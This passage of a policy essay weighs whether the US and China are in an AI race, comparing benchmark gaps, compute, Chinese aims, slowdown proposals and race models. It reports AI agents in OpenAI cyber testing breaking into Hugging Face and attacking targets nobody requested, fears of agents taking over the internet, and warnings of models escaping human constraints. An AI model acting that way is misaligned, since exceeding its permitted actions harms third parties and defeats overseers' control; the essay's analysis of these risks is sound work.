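It is harder to tell whether the race argument led to the chip sales. Sacks and Huang may well believe that the sales will keep China dependent on American chips, but Lutnick said in July 2025 that the return of the H20 was part of a trade deal in which China would supply magnets made from rare earths, metals that American manufacturers badly needed. The government's 25% share of the revenue also suggests motives other than the race, because it brings in money but does not make an H200 any less useful to the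 Chinese military or tie Chinese developers more closely to Nvidia.

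## Is China racing toward the same goal, and how far behind is it?

The race argument depends on China being close enough behind that a delay would let it catch up, and on China pursuing the same goal. Officials mostly take the shared goal for granted, but they describe the gap very differently. In clips that Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) played in June, Trump says "We are leading China by a lot" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially". That month, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months. All three could be right, because a country can be months behind on models and many years behind on chips.

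### Why "months behind" depends on the measure

China's lag in months is usually measured as the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is today. Someone who fears losing the race should care more about how long China will need to match today's best American model, which can only be forecast. The two gaps are equal only if both countries improve along the same curve. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), draws this distinction and finds that for recent Chinese models the second gap is about twice as long as the first.

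Newspapers often report percentages instead. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and from 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3%, "the lowest on record" (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because when a test gets too easy, every good model scores close to 100% and the gap shrinks, even if the models still differ a great deal on harder work.

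CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then China's strongest model, on nine benchmarks in April. On competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

To combine such results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Fitting this formula to all the results at once places every model on one scale, and success on a hard task reveals more about a strong model than success on an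 easy one. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. Developers can train towards popular public tests, so CAISI's private ones are probably a better guide. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results. It is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, gets a similar figure from its own index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

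Sacks's estimate of six to nine months was therefore a fair summary of the best evidence in June 2026. It may have been too low, because these comparisons count from the day a company releases a model. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training, the American lead is longer than the gap between release dates.

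### Kimi K3 and the lead that disappeared for a summer

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. It immediately ranked first on Code Arena: Frontend, a leaderboard for building web pages, where no Chinese model had ever been first. The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who said the gap could narrow to "weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

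The leaderboard measures taste as much as ability. People compare the work of two models and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes determine chess-style ratings. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 had 1,679 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,631, which it called a wide margin. On the usual scale, a 48-point lead means that voters would choose Kimi K3's page about 57% of the time. Customers pay for attractive web pages, so this result was a commercial success, but it is weak evidence about who is closer to AI that can do scientific research or win a war.

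Other tests followed within days. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) covered office work, Epoch AI tested mathematics, and the British and American governments' testing centres looked at hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | What models do | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend | Build web pages that people vote on | 1,679 | 1,631 |
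| AA-Briefcase | Produce office documents from thousands of files | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | about 39% | close to 90% |
| ExploitBench | Take full control of a program through a known flaw | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3 did best at the work most customers want and worst at the most difficult technical work. Moonshot's announcement listed 35 benchmarks, but none for cyberattacks and hardly any for mathematics. Axios reported that the model cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis found that on office work it took nearly an hour per task and ended up costing more, which can happen when a model with a low price per word uses many more words.

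The hacking results are preliminary, and the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The results also don't show that Kimi K3 is harmless. It completed the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Anyone with enough hardware could run it once Moonshot published the weights, so the lead of the best American models matters less to someone worried about cyberattacks.

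The blogger scaling01 calculated that China was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's general index and, using a preliminary score, about five months behind on Epoch AI's. On Epoch AI's index, China would need until about March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the first index but never on the second. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index because its method accounts for the difficulty of each test, whereas 58% of the weight in the other index goes to agents and fairly short coding tasks. Epoch AI's index seems the right choice for judging a race to superintelligence. Fedasiuk's claim that China had caught up was defensible for everyday usefulness but wrong for the hardest tasks.

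On 8 December, even the more favourable index had no Chinese model in its top ten, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, with more private questions and more complex tasks, which is why the best Chinese score in December was ten points below Kimi K3's in July. But new models added the last six points of the gap, as the best American score rose by seven points in little more than a month and the best Chinese score rose by one.

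Officials have been most willing to slow American companies down over cyber abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, was about half a year behind the best closed models in this area. The lead was therefore again close to what Sacks had said in June. A policy based on the exact number of months would have had to change twice in half a year.

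### Chips and computing power

The American lead is much larger in compute, where Trump's "by a lot" is accurate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates that difference. Nobody outside the company knows how many chips are there, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the number from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to calculate the electrical power of the computers inside. Blurred fans and a plume of water vapour suggested which buildings were running. They inferred from Huawei's sales which chips would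 fill the racks, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Each 910C does about three quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, while Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 each do about two and a half times the work of an H100.

The Horinger site has an estimated computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger draws an estimated 170 megawatts, or 18% of the 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 in September, so it needs more than twice as much power for the same amount of computing. China's advantage in electricity partly makes up for its weaker chips, but Huawei still has to make enough of them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents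 by early 2028.

Comparing one site in each country is not enough to measure the national gap, and at least two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger. The national shares of computing power suggest a ratio of about seven to one, half the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger. The ratio is smaller still in electrical power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of every kind in China and 56 in the United States. Smuggling adds more uncertainty, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate would be about a third of all the computing power China had.

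Chinese chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei has ambitious plans for better chips, but export controls restrict the foreign memory it needs. Without that memory, its output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

This makes it surprising that Chinese models are only months behind. One explanation is that repeating a breakthrough is easier than making one. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but competitors learned that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses this example to argue that an American breakthrough can speed China up. Chinese developers also learn more directly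 from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Copying helps a country less once its progress depends on how many AI systems it can run. If AI systems take over AI research, as supporters of the dominance doctrine expect, the country with seven times the chips can run far more of them and try far more ideas. The difference in what each side can do next could then be much larger than a gap of a few months between public models suggests.

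### Customers and factories

Sacks defines victory by whose technology the world uses, and China is strongest on this measure. A study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Downloads are a rough measure, since people may never run the models they download. But David Edelman, a former White House official who now works at MIT and Brookings, told Brookings that American companies privately admit to using Chinese models, despite being uneasy about them, because they cost about 5% as much as American ones.

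Revenue suggests the opposite. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Both findings can be true because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers pays the developer nothing. China may therefore gain users without earning much money. If those users run Chinese models on Nvidia chips, it is also unclear whether the Chinese or the American "technology stack" has won.

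The price advantage may also be temporary. In December, Huxiu reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost an average of $1.01 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, while the weaker Chinese model GLM-5.4 cost $5.08. But China has many more serious developers, any of which can release the next cheap model. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with China's "rotating cast of dozens".

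China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world's total that year and over eight times as many as the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most factory robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI, so the figure is better evidence of China's manufacturing strength than of its progress in AI. But the robots do give Chinese companies more places to use AI once it can control machines reliably. Edelman thinks power lies in this industrial use of AI, and says that while Americans look for benchmarks, the Chinese are "wiring the factory floor".

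### What China wants from AI

The main argument that China isn't racing towards superintelligence is that it is more interested in using AI than in building AGI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They see AI as a transformative technology, like computers and the internet, and want to use it in manufacturing, health care, education, drug discovery and government. He thinks American companies have an almost ideological focus on AGI that Chinese policymakers lack.

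Chinese policy largely supports him. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, whose main targets are for AI devices and agents to reach a 70% adoption rate by 2027 and 90% by 2030. That month Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, who researches Chinese AI for him, wrote in The New York Times that China cared far less than Silicon Valley about surpassing human intelligence and far more about using existing AI. Schmidt has been warning Washington about China for years, which makes the article more convincing. He and Xu still thought the United States could fall behind by neglecting everyday uses of AI.

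The heads of Chinese AI companies sound more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. Chan acknowledges that some founders talk about AGI but thinks the goal does not drive most of what they do. Talking about AGI also helps both Chinese and American companies attract investors and engineers.

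In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so its use is only weak evidence that Chinese leaders want to build AI that surpasses people.

State spending does not suggest a crash programme. China's government launched a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, in January 2025. That is only one of several channels for public money, but American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in one year, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global. These spending figures could miss a Chinese "Manhattan Project", which might well be secret, but the data centres it would need would be harder to hide because researchers can find them in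 satellite images.

The evidence of military interest is stronger. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was coming, and Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's open models to analyse intelligence. This is good evidence of an ordinary arms race, but it does not show a race to superintelligence, since an army can want better drones and faster analysis without wanting a machine smarter than people.

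Another difficulty for Chan's view is that China may be concentrating on applications because it lacks the chips to do anything else, in which case more chips could change its strategy. Chinese industry leaders were openly modest about their prospects at the start of the year, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

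Chinese officials have also started to discuss the danger that American officials call disproven. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Earlier that month China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

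The *Qiushi* essay matters because the party uses the journal to tell its officials what to think, although the essay is not policy, and a government that wants its richer rival to slow down has a reason to publish warnings about AI. The essay weakens the view that China would race ahead without any thought for the risks. It also weakens the view that Chinese leaders see AI only as a tool for factories, because people who fear an intelligence explosion must think one is possible, and some of them may conclude that China had better control it.

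### Is there a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that AI competition seems like a race mostly because people describe it as one. AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which ended the space race. They point out that weapons technology has always spread to rivals who could afford it, and expect AI to spread faster because it spreads through papers, products and employees who change jobs. They think a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer or cripple its rival, and that officials who want that should say so. They also see little lasting commercial advantage, because customers can easily switch models.

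They concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, where success depends on factories and hands-on experience. They think AI is different, but it depends on those same chips, and the compute figures suggest that this part of the American lead is quite durable. Their reply to the fast-takeoff argument is also incomplete. They expect self-improving AI to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, after which rivals would catch up. That may happen, but the dominance doctrine requires only one period in which the leader is far enough ahead to act.

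Sceptics disagree about who invented the race. Edelman agrees with Chan that the phrase oversimplifies, and he sees its use in America as largely "a rationalization of policy" after the fact. But he thinks the race is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where it serves a political and economic need. China's 2017 plan supports this view. The race is therefore not simply a Western construction, although the race to superintelligence in particular comes much more from California and Washington than from Beijing.

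Defenders of the race framing can answer that China's intentions matter less than its abilities. Governments change their minds, and a model good enough to run a factory may also be good enough to write cyberweapons or help build the next model. If China had the chips and the engineers, a few leaders could decide to switch from applications to superintelligence without having to explain themselves. This is a serious reason not to rely on the AI Plus plan. It also makes China's abilities the deciding factor, and what China lacks most at present is compute. Even if its goal changed suddenly, obtaining a million advanced chips would take years, and the effort would be partly visible.

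Arbel and Tokson, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, worry more that the framing could bring about the race it describes. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, one country arms itself out of caution, its rival sees a threat and arms in turn, and each takes the other's response as confirming its fears. This pressure can also affect safety decisions. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction on military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want.

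So far, China has reacted most clearly to American export controls. Chan says the controls slow Chinese developers but also push Beijing to build a chip industry that needs nothing from abroad. With plenty of its own chips, China would be better able to join a race to superintelligence if its leaders came to believe they were already in one.

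## If there is a race, does it follow that the United States must not slow down?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, puts the usual case against slowing down in a headline: if American companies hold back, China gains. But even someone who is sure there is a race needs four premises to conclude that the United States must not slow down:

1. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
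2. A Chinese lead in AI would be very dangerous.
3. Slowing down would cost the United States its lead.
4. Racing adds less danger than losing the race would.

The conclusion fails if any of these is false. For example, if China would slow down in return, both countries could be safer without either falling behind. The conclusion also depends on what slowing down means, since a delay of a few weeks would set the United States back far less than a ban on superintelligence.

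### What the proposals ask for

Most of the AI developers who want to slow down are not asking anyone to stop. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible, for example by finding ways for companies and countries to check each other's claims. Nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

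Earlier that month, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training because of the breach. Altman later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

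Amodei wants to slow down even though he accepts much of the race argument. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he called the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he still thought in January 2026 that slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on anyway.

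By September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

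His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, partly because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

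*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still rejects a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It proposes a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this rule, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

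At the end of that month, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman made their own proposal, which The Next Web reported. Developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. The disagreement matters because companies cannot prove to a rival that they have kept to a limit until they agree on what to measure.

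The people making these proposals have a commercial interest in them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. This conflict of interest is a good reason for governments rather than companies to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

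### Would China refuse to slow down?

Beijing rejected Amodei's September essay within two days. Leicht and Singer write that the foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI.

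Amodei's terms explain part of this reaction. In the same essay he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained to the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei wanted China to cooperate in slowing down while he openly sought to widen the American lead. A government that rejects this offer might still accept one that slows both countries equally. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should instead use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries.

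Some Chinese developers feel trapped in the race too. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to match him at this work within a year. He reasons that if he stopped working, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also says he doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, much as Americans who argue for racing don't want China to control it.

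Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Beijing may well change its position as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The November *Qiushi* essay, which warned Communist Party officials about an intelligence explosion, is a small sign that he could be right.

Some opponents of any agreement doubt that China would refuse one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing strongly favours international limits on AI because it is behind and expects to cheat while the United States obeys. If they are right, the main difficulty would be making sure China complied, since getting it to sign would be fairly easy. China's statements so far show that it won't slow down on American terms, but nobody has yet tested whether it would accept equal terms.

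### How dangerous would a Chinese lead be?

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that developers linked to the Communist Party would take risks with AI systems' goals and behaviour that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic had also argued, in May 2026, that democracies need to lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI.

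Bauschard, who teaches debating, thinks Amodei asserts this danger without showing it. A country could lead in models but not in drones, since drones also require minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units that know how to use them. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to name something China could do with it that the United States could not detect, counter or recover from. He also thinks Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese government.

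The contradiction affects only the military half of Amodei's case. The other half is the fear that careless Chinese developers could lose control of a powerful system and endanger everyone, which doesn't assume that the system would obey Beijing. But this fear doesn't clearly favour racing, because teaching Chinese developers to control their systems would also reduce the danger.

Cyberattacks come closer to the concrete example Bauschard wants. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the model carried out 80 to 90% of the work by itself, and about four intrusions succeeded. This is good evidence that China would use better AI against other countries. However, the attackers used an American model, so the US lead in the race did not protect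 the victims.

Another objection concerns China's intentions. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that Amodei himself thinks the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI for repression, which does not show that China would attack anyone else. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that Beijing is planning an invasion of Taiwan. Even Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but he objects to concluding from this that China would dominate the world. It is reasonable to fear a Chinese lead, but how much depends on what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts.

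### Would slowing down cost the lead?

Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only by the length of their lead over China. The best estimates in the previous section put that lead at between half a year and a year for most of 2026, so the "extra year or two" he hopes for is probably longer than the lead. The rest of the time would have to come from widening the lead or persuading China to slow down too, which is why he asks for both export controls and talks.

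Access to advanced chips may matter more to the US lead than a delay of a few months. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If he is right, the United States could require safety tests and still protect its lead by enforcing its export controls. Officials who allow chip sales to China but reject safety rules on the grounds that the rules would help China have their priorities backwards, unless the sales keep China dependent on US chips, as those officials hope.

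Slowing down might also slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to draw on. The accusations about distillation suggest that some Chinese progress comes from copying. If half of it did, a three-month American delay would shorten the US lead by about six weeks. The newsletter *America First* makes a similar suggestion about open models, but describes it as speculation. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of China's progress depends on American models.

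However, Chinese companies can copy only what they can access. American companies could slow China by releasing models later while continuing to improve them in private, which might also lengthen the American lead. But delaying releases would do little to prevent loss of control, since a system can cause harm before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Many of the proposals would slow development less than their opponents suggest. Three 90-day waits in a year would delay a company by about nine months only if all progress stopped during each wait. Under Amodei's speed limit, researchers could keep working and using their older models while they waited. The outside evaluators he wants would not have to delay anything unless they found a problem. People who claim that safety rules in general would give China the lead overlook these differences.

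### Is losing worse than racing?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race to superintelligence brings three dangers: the United States could lose anyway, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether, in which case it wouldn't matter who built it first.

They fear war partly because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a fight. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would also have a reason to strike first. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A large American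 lead could therefore make the world less safe for a while, even if the United States meant only to defend itself.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would upset the military balance so easily. Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They reply that a mistaken fear of attack could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

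Supporters of racing can also reply that these dangers would not disappear if only the United States slowed down, because China could still lose control of its own systems. The case for racing therefore depends on how much danger it adds and how much it improves the chance of winning.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of a disaster in which people lose control of AI by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 points. Racing is then worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be more than a quarter as bad as the disaster. Someone who thinks life under Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as extinction should race, but someone who thinks humanity could recover from it, terrible as it would be, may prefer to slow down. Officials who treat racing as obviously safer have to believe either that the added risk is tiny or that losing to China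 is close to the worst thing that could happen.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same comparison mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

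A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it dislikes the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ to win. Its expected value is then also about *s* − Δ, its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger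 than 1.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Both sides of the American debate can find support here. Supporters of export controls can say that doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety, while supporters of diplomacy can say that halving the enmity has the same effect. The two remedies can also work against each other. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

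Amodei's limit on slowing down assumes that China would take any risk to avoid an American victory. In the model, that is an enmity of 1, and the leader can give up exactly as much as its lead, which is his rule. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can give up twice its lead, because the follower would rather let a careful rival win than take a larger risk itself. If there are risks China would not take to avoid an American victory, his rule is too strict.

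Armstrong and colleagues also average over every possible lead. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1 and then learn each other's, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 and 42% at 0.5. With five teams at an enmity of 1, the chance rises to 83%. If neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance falls from 67% to 50%. A team that learns its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. News that a Chinese model has almost caught up, as in July 2026, could have that effect on American companies.

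These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The model assumes a single contest with one winner, in which precautions only slow a team down. In practice, safety work can also make a product more reliable, and companies that compete for customers do not have to finish first. The model also leaves out agreements between rivals, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that these could help avoid the dangerous result.

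### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Whether an agreement could hold depends on what each country wants most. Axios compares the AI companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Many people in Washington describe the contest between the countries similarly. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, they treat it as a zero-sum struggle in which whoever reaches something like AGI wins.

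In a stag hunt, by contrast, both sides prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the others to stay has no reason to leave, but one who doubts them will go after a hare. The following table shows one country's payoffs in each game, using made-up numbers where higher is better.

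| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| We race, they hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| We hold back, they race | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more than holding back whatever the rival does, so trust makes no difference. In the stag hunt, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back too is more than two thirds. At exactly two thirds, holding back and racing both average about 2.7 points.

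The game the countries are in depends partly on what their leaders believe about AI. If a race can end with people losing control of AI, racing is dangerous even for a country whose rival holds back, and both countries do best if both hold back. A leader who dismisses that danger as a hoax, as Trump has done, will see only the possible gains from racing. The United States and China could therefore be in a stag hunt that one or both of them mistake for a prisoner's dilemma.

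Verification matters in both games. In a stag hunt, it gives each side grounds to trust the other. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, but AI development goes on for years, so each country can promise to hold back only as long as the other does. If each can detect cheating quickly, a cheater gains little before the other side starts racing again. The promise does little to deter cheating if detection takes a year and the lead is only half a year.

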